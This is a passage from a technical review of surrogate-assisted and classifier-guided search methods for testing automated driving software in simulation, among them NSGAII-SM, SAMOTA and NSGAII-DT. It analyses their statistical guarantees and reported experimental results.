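That figure applies to one prediction for one scenario, whereas the lemma needs all of them to hold. In the experiment on PeVi, the pedestrian-warning system, each round had ten new scenarios and three objectives, which makes 30 optimistic bounds. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 30 hold is

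0.975³⁰ ≈ 0.47.

If the errors were independent, the probability that no bound fails over nine rounds would be about one in a thousand. They probably aren't, since a network that misjudges one scenario is likely to misjudge similar ones. This raises the probability, but it would reach 97.5% only if all 30 bounds always held or failed together.

A failed bound also may not change the archive. If e's true values were 4.4 metres and 5 seconds, its distance would be below the optimistic value of 4.5 metres, but a would still dominate it and NSGA-II would discard it too. The bounds that matter most are those of the scenarios that never run, about two per round in the PeVi experiment. Again assuming independence, their six bounds would all hold with a probability of 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.86 in one round and about 0.25 over nine rounds. About three searches in four would then skip at least one scenario that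 was better than its optimistic prediction on some objective, though not necessarily one that belonged in the archive.

Even this may be too favourable, because the scenarios that the algorithm skips are not a random sample.

One remedy is to widen the margins. For all 30 bounds to hold with a probability of at least 97.5%, each could fail only 0.025/30 ≈ 0.08% of the time. With normally distributed errors, the margin would grow by 60%, from 1.96 to 3.14 standard deviations, and the algorithm could skip fewer runs. *Beyond Grids* (2020) applies a similarly strict standard in a related search method, which compares designs by their optimistic and pessimistic outcomes and discards one only if the decision is right "with overwhelming probability". Wider margins help with ordinary errors, but they would not have caught the dangerous version of f, whose true distance is 2.5 metres below the prediction,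 five times the margin.

### Ties within a front

The lemma also has a gap that does not depend on the margins. Its proof relies only on dominance, but NSGA-II uses crowding distance to choose between scenarios that don't dominate each other. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues include crowding distance in the ranking that the lemma refers to, so the lemma can be false.

Suppose an archive with three places holds u (0, 10), v (4, 5) and w (10, 0). A new scenario, r, has a prediction of (5.7, 4.5), a margin of 0.5 and true values of (5.4, 4.6). Both true values are above the optimistic values, (5.2, 4), so the lemma's condition holds. None of the four scenarios dominates another. The archive keeps u and w because they are at the ends of the front, which leaves one place for either v or r.

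| Values used for r | Crowding distance of v | Crowding distance of r | Scenario kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (5.2, 4) | 0.52 + 0.60 = 1.12 | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | v |
| True (5.4, 4.6) | 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | r |

NSGAII-SM keeps scenario v and never simulates scenario r, whereas NSGA-II keeps r. The results differ because crowding distance depends on a scenario's neighbours. An optimistic prediction for r, a neighbour of v, can make v look more isolated than it is.

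A single tie has little effect, because the algorithm replaces one undominated scenario with another. But ties become common as a search converges and more of the pool moves to the first front. Ben Abdessalem's 2019 dissertation, *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, repeats the lemma with the same proof, so the gap remains. The algorithm could close it by simulating every candidate on the last front, which fits only partly into the archive, before comparing crowding distances, but this would take more runs.

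### The PeVi experiment

To train the surrogates, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues simulated 1,000 scenarios spread widely over PeVi's five-dimensional search space. For each of the three fitness functions they compared 18 neural network configurations, which combined three training algorithms, three layer sizes and two training lengths. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a network on four fifths of the runs, tests it on the rest and repeats this until every run has served as a test. The best networks had these scores:

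| Fitness function | R² | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to the car | 0.99 | ±0.2 standard deviations |
| Smallest distance to the warning area | 0.84 | ±0.8 standard deviations |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.89 | ±0.65 standard deviations |

The margins in the last column follow from R² if the errors are normally distributed. With an R² of 0.84, for example, 16% of the variance is unexplained. The standard deviation of the error is then √0.16 = 40% of the fitness function's standard deviation, and 1.96 times that is about 0.8 standard deviations. Even at this fairly high R², the margin is so wide that the algorithm can skip a scenario only if it is predicted to be much worse than those in the archive.

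PeVi may also have been unusually easy to predict. It only warns the driver, and in these tests the car and the pedestrian keep a constant speed whatever it does. All three fitness values therefore depend on the geometry of the encounter and not on whether PeVi detects the pedestrian. A surrogate for an emergency braking system would have to learn what the software does, because braking changes the car's movement. Because PeVi's fitness values don't depend on detection, its surrogate cannot predict the fault that testers care about most, a missed pedestrian. If the algorithm skips a scenario because the predicted distances look harmless, testers don't learn whether the camera would have missed the pedestrian.

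Ben Abdessalem and colleagues then ran NSGA-II, NSGAII-SM and random search 40 times each, for 150 minutes per run. NSGAII-SM averaged 7.9 simulations per round instead of ten, so the budget of about 75 simulations covered 9.5 rounds instead of 7.5.

For the first 50 minutes, the results of both algorithms varied widely. After that, NSGAII-SM had the better average hypervolume and generational distance, and its hypervolume varied less between runs. The gap in average hypervolume narrowed after about 120 minutes. The differences in hypervolume were not statistically significant, which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues attribute to the small number of runs. But forty runs should usually reveal a large difference, so any real advantage is probably modest. The 80% and 90% margins both gave worse results than the 95% margin, although the 80% margin had been slightly the fastest in the supercharger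 study.

The worst of the 40 runs was much better with NSGAII-SM than with NSGA-II. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues consider this important because a tester with little time may run the search only once, and they call NSGAII-SM the safer choice. However, this compares only one run from each algorithm, and if the two were equally good, NSGAII-SM would still have the better worst run half the time.

NSGAII-SM's advantage over random search was clearer. From 30 minutes onwards, its hypervolume was significantly better, with a large effect size. The researchers showed engineers at the partner company several scenarios from the searches in which PeVi missed a pedestrian directly in front of the car or detected them only just before the collision. The company's manual testing had not covered these scenarios.

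The experiment did not compare how many such detection failures each algorithm found. Nejati and colleagues, whose team includes an author of the 2016 study, later warned that measures of a Pareto front may not relate directly to a test generator's purpose. In 2023 they repeated two of their group's earlier surrogate studies, but not this one. In their survey, they found no replications by anyone else. The survey lists NSGAII-SM among three methods that use surrogates to filter out poor candidates and simulate the rest.

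### Paying for the training runs

The 150 minutes do not include the 1,000 training runs, which take about 33 hours at two minutes each. To complete 9.5 rounds, NSGA-II would need 95 simulations instead of 75, so each search with NSGAII-SM saves about 20 runs, or 40 minutes. It takes

1,000 / 20 = 50 searches

to recover the cost of training. The number is the same for a faster or slower simulator, since both the cost and the saving are simulation runs.

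Engineers could run fifty searches if they tested every new version of the software. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues mention that engineers often change PeVi and need quick results. The PeVi surrogates would remain valid after such a change because the fitness values don't depend on the software. A surrogate for an emergency brake might need new training runs after every change. Before the next change, it would then have to save at least as much simulation time as those runs used.

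The break-even figure treats the training runs as pure cost, although they are also tests. A tester who checks them for failures gets a broad sample of the search space, equal in size to about 13 searches. In the supercharger study, the training runs came mainly from an exploration phase that the method used anyway to choose a promising region. Matinnejad and colleagues added runs only if the region contained fewer than 200. Their surrogate also improved during the search because the algorithm refitted it after every simulation. The networks in NSGAII-SM stay fixed, and Ben Abdessalem and colleagues list refitting as future work. (The survey by Nejati and colleagues nevertheless classifies them as surrogates that improve over time.)

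### Skipping by verdict

Jodat and colleagues use the margin differently, because they want to know which scenarios pass and which fail, not only which are worst. Their algorithm skips a simulation if the whole interval around the prediction is on one side of the failure threshold, and runs it otherwise.

This rule makes the opposite choices to NSGAII-SM in the six-scenario example. With the same oracle (3.5 metres and 3 seconds), e passes and d fails throughout their intervals, so the algorithm simulates neither. Scenario f could pass or fail, so the algorithm simulates it and finds the failure that NSGAII-SM missed. However, it labels d a failure without running it, and a search that uses this rule ranks d by its predicted values. Wrong predictions can therefore influence the search, and a predicted failure may be spurious, which only simulating it would reveal.

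Their margin is just the mean absolute error, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one-in-five chance that simulation would give the opposite verdict for a scenario whose interval barely clears the threshold.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues tested this rule as a baseline for their own method. They compared NSGA-II using only a detailed simulator with the same search using a surrogate to skip runs, and ran each version six times on three driving tests. In one of these, the cut-in test, a slower car moves into the lane in front of the car under test. The researchers confirmed all failures in the detailed simulator, grouped the failures from all methods in the study by how the runs unfolded, and measured the share of groups each method found.

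| Test | Scenarios evaluated (without → with surrogate) | Confirmed failures | Groups of failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, CARLA | 360 → 310 | 76 → 164 | 60% → 11% |
| Cut-in, CARLA | 320 → 825 | 129 → 88 | 83% → 17% |
| Highway lane change, BeamNG | 70 → 267 | 16 → 37 | 77% → 55% |

In the braking test, the search with a surrogate found more than twice as many failures while evaluating fewer scenarios, so saved time does not explain the gain. A plausible explanation is that the surrogate's smooth predictions led the search quickly to one dangerous region, where it found many similar failures. This would also explain why it found so few of the groups.

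In the cut-in test, the surrogate let the search evaluate more than two and a half times as many scenarios, but the search found about a third fewer failures. Individual searches found between 15 and 125 failures. The published counts do not show whether this happened because the predictions drew the search towards safe scenarios or because the algorithm skipped many scenarios that would have failed.

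The surrogate came closest to serving its purpose in the highway test, where one BeamNG run takes more than five minutes. With it, the search evaluated nearly four times as many scenarios and found more than twice as many failures. However, the six-hour budget excludes the time spent confirming predicted failures in BeamNG. If all 37 failures had needed an extra run, confirmation would have added about three hours to each search.

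Training took less time than in the PeVi study. On the braking test, the search took 142 seconds per confirmed failure without a surrogate and 66 seconds with one, excluding training. Sorokin and colleagues report 99 seconds when the training time is divided among the six searches, which implies about nine hours of training in total. With all the training time counted toward a single search, that search would have taken about 265 seconds per failure, almost twice as long as without a surrogate. The surrogate would have saved time overall only from the third search onward. These figures count every failure equally, although the 164 failures found with the surrogate came from far fewer groups than the 76 found without it.

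## Surrogates for many safety requirements at once

NSGAII-SM uses dominance to decide which simulations to skip, but dominance becomes rare as the number of requirements grows. With many requirements, a surrogate could rarely rule out a scenario, so the search would have to simulate nearly all of them. MOSA and FITEST avoid this reliance on dominance, but they simulate every scenario they generate.

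Ul Haq and colleagues developed SAMOTA (Surrogate-Assisted Many-Objective Testing Approach), an algorithm that sets a separate search target for each requirement and uses surrogates to predict simulation results. It breeds and ranks scenarios using only these predictions, often for hundreds of generations, and then simulates a few of them.

### The algorithm step by step

SAMOTA needs a fitness function and a threshold for each requirement, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane and the largest distance allowed. The search favours higher values, which are worse for the car. It keeps targeting a requirement until a simulated run breaks it.

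1. **Start.** The algorithm generates a small, widely spread set of scenarios and simulates them. It stores every run in a database and every scenario that breaks an open requirement in an archive. The tester can also supply a database of earlier runs.
2. **Global search.** For each open requirement, the algorithm trains an ensemble of Kriging, a polynomial and a radial basis function network on the whole database. It then runs a many-objective search on the predictions. For each open requirement it remembers the scenario with the worst predicted violation and the one on which the three models disagree most.
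3. **First check.** It simulates these scenarios, at most two per open requirement, and updates the database, the archive and the list of open requirements.
4. **Local search.** For each requirement still open, it takes the most promising runs in the database and groups them into clusters of similar scenarios. It fits one surrogate to each cluster and runs a genetic search on it, starting from the cluster's own members.
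5. **Second check.** It simulates the best predicted scenario from each cluster and updates everything again.
6. **Repeat or stop.** It returns to step 2 until the time budget runs out, then outputs the archive and the database. A later test can start from that database.

Suppose a search has six requirements and no earlier runs. It simulates six scenarios, and one of them breaks a requirement. The global search then trains five ensembles, each on those six runs, and proposes up to ten scenarios. If all ten are simulated and one breaks a second requirement, four requirements remain unbroken and the database holds 16 runs. Ul Haq and colleagues build clusters from the top 20% of the database but require at least five runs in a cluster. Since 20% of 16 is about three, the algorithm uses the best five runs for each requirement. That gives at most one cluster and one more simulation per requirement,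 so the first round uses about 20 simulations.

A global surrogate models the whole search space from few simulation runs, so it captures only the rough shape of the fitness function. A local surrogate models a small region where the function has a simpler shape, and the search can use it to choose which way to move within that region.

Earlier optimisation methods built local surrogates in two other ways. One was to fit a surrogate around every promising run. The top 20% of a 587-run database is 117 runs, so six open requirements would need about 700 surrogates, each proposing a scenario to simulate. The other was to fit a single surrogate to all the promising runs, even if they were far apart. If a car hits pedestrians both on a foggy bend and on a sunny straight road, that surrogate has to fit both situations and everything in between. Clustering keeps the number of surrogates small without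 mixing such cases.

SAMOTA clusters points with HDBSCAN, which treats isolated points as noise and assigns them to no cluster. A single near-failure in an unusual part of the search space may therefore get no local surrogate, so only the global search can follow it up.

### Why simulate an uncertain scenario

The global search chooses half of its scenarios because the models disagree about them. Simulating one can be useful even if the car passes, because the result corrects the models for every later round.

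In the earlier example with three walking speeds, the polynomial and Kriging disagreed far more at 3.5 m/s than at 1.0 m/s, so 3.5 m/s is the speed to simulate. The result is far from a failure, but adding it and refitting the polynomial changes the prediction for 3.0 m/s from 4.92 to 3.05 metres. The true value is 3.48 metres, so the error falls from 1.44 to 0.43 metres even though 3.0 m/s was never simulated.

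The benefit is larger with several requirements, because one simulation run gives a fitness value for each of them. A scenario chosen because the models' predictions about lane keeping differ also adds a training run for the surrogates that predict collisions.

If the search didn't also pick scenarios whose predictions are uncertain, it would mostly simulate those that its models already predict are dangerous. If the models wrongly predicted that a region was safe, the search would skip it and never collect the data needed to correct them.

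SAMOTA measures only how much the models' predictions differ, not whether the scenario could be a failure. Suppose the models predict between 20 and 40 metres of clearance for one scenario and between 0 and 5 metres for another. SAMOTA would simulate the first, even though the car passes easily in every prediction. A rule based on optimistic values would choose the second. SAMOTA also picks the most uncertain scenario only from those that the global search generates.

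### What the final simulation guarantees

As in NSGAII-SM, a wrong prediction cannot add a false failure to the archive. If a surrogate predicts a crash but the car passes in simulation, the search has used up one simulation, and the result becomes training data.

Within a single global search, however, the algorithm stops searching for violations of a requirement once it finds a scenario predicted to cause one. A false alarm can therefore end that search early, although the algorithm considers the requirement again in the next round.

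SAMOTA has no limit on the number of failures it can miss. NSGAII-SM skips a simulation only when the margin of error justifies it, whereas SAMOTA simulates only the scenarios picked by its two selection rules and discards the rest without such a check. If its three models agree that a failing scenario is safe, neither rule will pick it.

A poor surrogate mainly slows NSGAII-SM by widening its margins. SAMOTA simulates about the same number of scenarios per round however bad its predictions are, so its choices get worse but the output looks the same. A tester can compare the predicted and simulated values of the chosen scenarios, but this leaves out the scenarios the search discarded.

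If SAMOTA finds no violation of a requirement, its results don't show whether the system satisfies the requirement or the surrogates led the search to the wrong places.

### The Pylot experiment

Ul Haq and colleagues tested SAMOTA on the driving stack Pylot in the simulator CARLA. They used six requirements:

- follow the centre of the lane
- avoid collisions with other vehicles
- avoid collisions with pedestrians
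- avoid collisions with static objects, such as traffic signs
- obey traffic rules, such as traffic lights
- reach the destination within a given time.

The scenarios varied at least nine attributes, including road type, route, other vehicles, pedestrian density, weather and time of day.

The researchers first compared six versions of the local search, pairing each of three types of surrogate with two ways of building it, either one per cluster or one for all the promising runs. Each version started from a database of 587 simulated scenarios, chosen to cover every combination of values for any four attributes. They ran each version 20 times, simulated the scenarios it proposed, and averaged the worst violation over the six requirements.

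Clustering gave significantly better results for all three types of surrogate. The clustered version beat the unclustered one in about 90% of pairwise comparisons between runs for polynomials, 78% for radial basis function networks and 76% for Kriging, with ties counted as half. With clustering, the three types did not differ significantly, and Ul Haq and colleagues used radial basis function networks from then on.

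They then compared SAMOTA with MOSA, FITEST and random search. One version of SAMOTA started with the 587 runs and another with an empty database. Each of the five approaches ran 20 times for two hours, or 200 hours in total, and all the experiments together took more than 300 hours. They scored each search by the share of the six requirements for which it found a violation. The table shows how often a search using the approach on the left scored higher than one using the approach at the top, again counting ties as half.

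| Approach | Random search | MOSA | FITEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOTA, 587 earlier runs | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SAMOTA, empty database | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MOSA | 0.56 | – | 0.53 |
| FITEST | 0.52 | 0.47 | – |

All six advantages of SAMOTA were statistically significant. MOSA and FITEST were not significantly better than random search. Even the best approach broke fewer than three of the six requirements on average, but some requirements may have been impossible to break, so the scores are useful only for comparing the approaches.

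Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the result to the number of generations. MOSA and FITEST completed about five generations in two hours, while SAMOTA completed more than 800 on its surrogates. The comparison overstates how much more SAMOTA learned. At six scenarios per generation, MOSA and FITEST each ran about 30 simulations. If SAMOTA had time for a similar number, it completed only one or two rounds of its main loop. Each local search ran for 200 generations, so four local searches account for 800.

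Without earlier runs, the surrogates must also have been crude. A second-degree polynomial in nine parameters has 55 coefficients, more than the number of runs available to fit them. The researchers infer from SAMOTA's success that its surrogates were accurate enough to guide the search, but they don't report prediction errors for this comparison. Perhaps rough predictions are enough to beat five generations of ordinary evolution. Some of the gain could also come from simulating uncertain scenarios, which spreads the simulations more widely. The researchers didn't test SAMOTA without the uncertain scenarios or with only one of its two searches, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The evidence for simulating uncertain scenarios comes from optimisation benchmarks, not driving tests.

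The 587 earlier runs helped SAMOTA only at the start. With them, it was ahead of every other approach throughout. With an empty database, it was behind MOSA for the first 40 minutes but had caught up with the other version of SAMOTA after about 80, and the final difference between the two was not significant. At five to ten minutes each, 587 simulations take 49 to 98 hours, as long as 24 to 49 complete searches. Starting with these runs makes sense only if they already exist from earlier testing or the tester needs results within the first hour.

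The two-hour budget also favours SAMOTA. Ul Haq and colleagues expect its lead to shrink if MOSA and FITEST can run for many more generations, but they consider such long budgets unrealistic.

Their score counts broken requirements rather than failures. Once a simulated run has broken a requirement, SAMOTA stops looking for other ways to break it, so a car that hits pedestrians in three different situations may get only one entry in the archive. To find all the failures, a tester would need to keep searching for violations of requirements that are already broken.

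### Which surrogate type to use

In most later comparisons, the type of surrogate mattered less than how it was used. In *DreamTest*, Kriging, polynomial and radial basis function models had similar average precision on a simulated car (0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, against 0.115 for a random ranking), and all three scored below a model that imitates the whole run.

The method of Jodat and colleagues switches to whichever surrogate type currently has the lowest error. It was the single best compromise between accuracy and number of labelled tests on four of 12 requirements, and one of several best compromises on the other eight. SAMOTA could switch types this way in its global search, but in its local search a cluster of five runs leaves almost none to hold out for measuring errors.

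*An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that Kriging suits wide search spaces and polynomial regression suits narrow ones. This fits the Pylot results, in which polynomial regression gained the most from clustering.

### When the surrogates take longer than the simulator

In *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models*, Ling and Menzies (2023) ran SAMOTA on five small control models written in Simulink, a graphical modelling language. They inserted artificial faults into each model and measured the share of faults that each test set detected. They ran each approach 20 times, and the table compares SAMOTA with random testing for test sets of the same size.

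| Model | Time, SAMOTA | Time, random | Faults detected, SAMOTA | Faults detected, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physical model | 4.3 hours | 2.5 minutes | 73% | 73% |
| Cruise control | 17.7 hours | 7.6 minutes | 100% | 92% |
| Clutch | 120 hours | 20 minutes | 94% | 100% |
| Car windows | 25.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 97% | 100% |
| Two water tanks | 32.5 hours | 1 hour | 100% | 100% |

SAMOTA took between 10 and 358 times as long as random testing and found more faults on only one model. Ling and Menzies acknowledge that their models may not need long simulations. When simulations are short, training surrogates can take longer than running the scenarios. In the Pylot experiment, the two-hour budget included SAMOTA's own computing time, which was small compared with simulation runs of several minutes.

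Ling and Menzies also say that SAMOTA's running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. There is no obvious reason for this in the algorithm, which trains one ensemble for each open requirement. That suggests roughly proportional growth for a database of a given size. Something else also affects the running time, because in their own results SAMOTA took 3.7 times as long on the clutch as on the water tanks, although both have seven outputs and therefore the same number of objectives.

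The fault detection results are weak evidence about SAMOTA's search. The models had no safety requirements with thresholds, so Ling and Menzies used the objective values of one random scenario in their place. Once SAMOTA found a scenario with a higher value for an objective, it counted that objective as achieved and stopped optimizing it. This setup did little to push the search toward scenarios much more extreme than a random test.

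### Several requirements in later research

*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a common platform for testing driving software in CARLA, with 12 driving systems and five testing methods. It lists SAMOTA among methods that are hard to reuse because each was built around its own scenarios, simulator and driving software. The paper's results are demonstrations, and it leaves systematic comparisons of methods for later.

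Drivora can also run simulations in parallel, and the number completed grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators. This could reduce SAMOTA's advantage, because with six simulators MOSA could run a whole generation of six scenarios in about the time one takes now. SAMOTA could run its chosen scenarios in parallel too, but it would still have to wait for the results before training the next set of surrogates.

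*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), from the team that developed SAMOTA, replaces the surrogates with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Its method, MORLOT, changes the car's surroundings during the run to find violations of as many independent requirements as possible. A SAMOTA surrogate cannot simply be used for this, because it predicts the result from settings fixed before the run starts.

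Requirements are often interdependent. A car that hits a parked van will probably also fail to reach its destination on time, so one crash could break two of Pylot's six requirements. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, search for scenarios that break several requirements at once. They tested the driving system Interfuser in CARLA on six roads and compared two learning methods, neither of which uses a surrogate. One method adds up the rewards for the requirements with equal weights, while the other keeps them separate and learns to handle many weightings.

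The two methods were about equally effective in many cases. Keeping the rewards separate generally produced more scenarios that violated requirements, and consistently more varied ones, while adding the rewards together tended to produce more severe violations. The results also depended on which requirements were combined and, to a lesser extent, on the road. SAMOTA has no mechanism for finding scenarios that violate several requirements at once, because it searches for each requirement separately and can return a different scenario for each.

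## Learning which regions of the scenario space contain failures

NSGAII-SM and SAMOTA use models to predict simulation results so that the search can skip some runs. A model can also learn which regions of the search space contain failures, and the search can then generate its next scenarios there. With this second approach, the search still simulates every scenario it generates, so a wrong model cannot add spurious failures. It can still cause missed failures, because the search stops looking in regions that the model classifies as safe.

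### A decision tree as a map of failures

NSGAII-DT, which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues published in 2018, guides NSGA-II with a decision tree. Ben Abdessalem gives the full algorithm in the 2019 dissertation:

1. Run NSGA-II over the whole search space for a few rounds.
2. Label every scenario simulated so far as a pass or a failure, and fit a decision tree to the labels.
3. Pick out the leaves (the ends of the branches) in which more than half of the scenarios failed.
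4. Run NSGA-II for five rounds inside each of these leaves, starting from the scenarios already there and keeping new ones within the leaf's limits. Leave out any leaf with at least 95% failures, since there is little left to learn about it.
5. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose a tester has simulated 100 scenarios of the pedestrian braking test and 20 of them failed. A tree might divide them like this:

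| Leaf | Scenarios | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger distance of 35 m or more | 40 | 1 |
| Below 35 m, pedestrian slower than 0.9 m/s | 18 | 1 |
| Below 35 m, pedestrian at 0.9 m/s or faster, car slower than 40 km/h | 20 | 3 |
| Below 35 m, pedestrian at 0.9 m/s or faster, car at 40 km/h or faster | 22 | 15 |

CART, the algorithm Ben Abdessalem used to build the trees, tries thresholds on every parameter and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of failures in a group. For all 100 scenarios, it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. After the split at 35 metres, the two groups have impurities of 0.05 (one failure in 40) and 0.43 (19 in 60), a size-weighted average of 0.28. CART then splits each group in the same way.

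According to the last leaf in the table, the test will probably fail if the pedestrian starts to cross less than 35 metres ahead of the car and walks at 0.9 m/s or faster, and the car is travelling at 40 km/h or more. An engineer can compare this rule with the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop, plus seven metres if the software takes half a second to react. Failures with a trigger distance of 30 metres therefore suggest that the software reacts too late. With a trigger distance of 15 metres, the car could not have stopped in time, and the engineer might raise the lower limit of the trigger distance range.

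NSGAII-DT would continue the search from the 22 scenarios in that leaf. Five of the 20 known failures lie outside it, and the search would not follow them up.

### Emergency braking: the original study

The original study tested an automated emergency brake in PreScan, with nine inputs. Five describe the car and the pedestrian, as in the PeVi study, and the other four are precipitation, fog, visibility range and the shape of the road. Those four alone have 11,242 possible combinations. A run counted as a failure if the system detected a pedestrian in front of the car with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

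Ben Abdessalem ran NSGAII-DT and plain NSGA-II 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. NSGAII-DT found 731 distinct failures in total (about 49 per run), and NSGA-II found 411 (about 27 per run). NSGAII-DT also had significantly better hypervolume and spread (how evenly the scenarios on a front are spaced). Its generational distance was better too, but not significantly.

Some of the gain may come from extra rounds of breeding. NSGAII-DT completed about 30 rounds in 24 hours and NSGA-II about 22, because most of the populations inside the decision tree's leaves were smaller than NSGA-II's fixed population of 100. The experiment did not test plain NSGA-II with smaller populations, which would have separated this effect from that of the decision tree.

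The failing regions shrank as the search went on, from an average of 17.2% of the search space in the first tree of each run to 3.5% in the last. The share of failures that the tree classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. Both shares were measured on the scenarios used to fit the tree, so they would probably be lower on new ones.

In the dissertation, an early decision tree fitted to 1,200 scenarios has a single leaf with mostly failures. This leaf covers curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres where the pedestrian moves at 7.2 km/h or faster and within a certain range of directions. Of its 230 scenarios, 69% failed. That is about 160 of roughly 250 failures, so more than a third of the known failures were outside the region where the search would continue. A later tree has three such leaves, which cover about 8% of the search space and contain nearly three quarters of the known failures.

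Ben Abdessalem showed regions from the best-fitting tree to three senior engineers at the partner company, two of whom had not worked on the research. They understood the rules and found them plausible. On a curve, for example, the camera sees a pedestrian late, which leaves little time to brake. The engineers suggested a camera with a wider field of view, or a second camera, and a message telling drivers to slow down on curves in residential areas.

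The trees also helped the researchers find a bug. Early results unexpectedly left curved roads out of the dangerous regions, and the researchers traced this to an error in the system's time-to-collision output that had caused some collisions to count as passes. A list of individual failures would have been less likely to reveal the problem, because it does not show which kinds of scenario are missing.

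### Automated parking: the replication

Nejati and colleagues repeated the comparison in their valet-parking study. Two researchers who had not worked on the original ran the experiment with the same simulator, mutation settings and crossover settings.

| | Emergency braking (original) | Valet parking (replication) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs varied | 9 | 3 |
| Repetitions and budget | 15 runs of 24 hours | 10 runs of 300 minutes |
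| Distinct failures, NSGAII-DT | 731 | 1,733 |
| Distinct failures, NSGA-II | 411 | 639 |
| Hypervolume | NSGAII-DT ahead to the end | NSGAII-DT ahead early, equal by the end |
| Spread | NSGAII-DT clearly better | almost no difference |
| Generational distance | NSGAII-DT slightly better | NSGAII-DT slightly better until NSGA-II overtook it at the end |

NSGAII-DT found more failures in both studies, 1.8 times as many in the original and 2.7 times as many in the replication. The results for the quality of the Pareto fronts differed. The gap in hypervolume narrowed over time and then held steady in the original, but it closed completely in the replication. The original's advantage in spread did not recur in the replication.

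Nejati and colleagues think the measures are partly responsible. Spread and generational distance are hard to compare between populations of different sizes, and NSGAII-DT's population changes size during a search. They trust hypervolume more because it does not have this problem, but hypervolume is also the measure on which NSGAII-DT lost its lead.

A plausible explanation is the size of the search space. With three inputs and about a thousand simulations, NSGA-II can probably find a good front without help, so the tree only speeds up the search. With nine inputs, NSGA-II may still be far from the best front when time runs out. The two studies also used different driving software, fitness functions and failure thresholds, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

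The higher failure counts need some caution too. The replication counted two failures as distinct if they differed in at least one input value. A search that stays inside a failing region produces many such pairs, for instance by moving the pedestrian's start back by a tenth of a second. (How to count failures more fairly is a question for any method that claims to find more of them.)

### Curved regions instead of boxes

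Each split in a decision tree tests one parameter, so every leaf is a box, but failures often lie along a diagonal. In the braking example, a car travelling at 50 km/h without braking hits a pedestrian walking at about 2.8 m/s when the trigger distance is 15 metres, and one walking at about 0.9 m/s when it is 45 metres. A box that contains both cases also contains a pedestrian walking at 2.8 m/s with a trigger distance of 45 metres, who is already six metres past the centreline when the car arrives. A tree can follow the diagonal more closely with many small boxes, but it needs enough simulated scenarios to fill them.

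Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, replaced the tree with a support vector machine. This type of classifier looks for the boundary that separates passes from failures with the widest possible margin. In their version the boundary can curve, because the classifier scores a scenario x by its distance from scenarios the search has already simulated:

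f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Here yᵢ is 1 if scenario xᵢ failed and −1 if it passed, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The classifier predicts a failure where f(x) is positive. A larger γ makes each simulated scenario's influence more local, so the boundary can bend more sharply. The algorithm picks γ and the penalty for misclassified scenarios by cross-validation on the existing runs, without new simulations.

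The algorithm, NSGA-II-SVM, runs a few rounds of NSGA-II and then trains its classifier on all scenarios simulated so far. It draws random scenarios from the whole search space until 30 of them fall inside the predicted failing region, and simulates those 30. The best scenarios found so far, with failures ranked ahead of passes, become the starting population for the next rounds of NSGA-II. Those rounds can search the whole space, whereas NSGAII-DT must stay inside its leaves.

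Sorokin and Kerscher tested the algorithm on a valet-parking system with three parameters, running each method ten times with about 1,000 simulations per run. NSGA-II-SVM found an average of 93 distinct failures, compared with 69 for NSGAII-DT and 28 for random search. Its hypervolume was also significantly better, with a large effect size. Its generational distance and spread were significantly better too, but those effects were small or negligible.

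They divided the plane of the two fitness values, distance and car speed, into a grid and counted all failures in the same cell as one. The count therefore reflects the variety of outcomes, not of the circumstances that produced them. A small region of the search space could fill many cells if the car's speed at the closest point varied enough within it. This may be why random search did badly here, although it covered the failing regions better than NSGA-II in the parking study that measured coverage in the search space.

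Sorokin and Kerscher call their evaluation preliminary. They expect the classifier to give weaker guidance when only a few inputs cause failures, because it has few failures to learn from. Drawing random scenarios until enough fall inside the region also becomes slow when the search space has many dimensions and the region is small. The method also describes the region with a weighted sum of exponentials, which engineers can't discuss the way they can a rule like "curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres". Readability was one of the main reasons Ben Abdessalem chose trees.

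### From cheap verdicts to rules about failures

A search that stays inside failing regions collects little evidence about where those regions end. Jodat and colleagues wanted to describe the boundary with a failure model, a set of rules that separates failing scenarios from passing ones. Learning such rules takes many labelled scenarios from the whole search space. They collect these scenarios with the interval rule described earlier, which runs a simulation only if the prediction interval crosses the failure threshold.

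The method samples new scenarios at random, and the simulator mostly runs those close to the predicted boundary. This produces more labelled tests in the same computing time. On one small control model, the method labelled 3,433 tests, ten of them incorrectly. With support vector regression as the only surrogate, it labelled 1,045 tests, six incorrectly. With random forests, it labelled 3,500, about 70 incorrectly.

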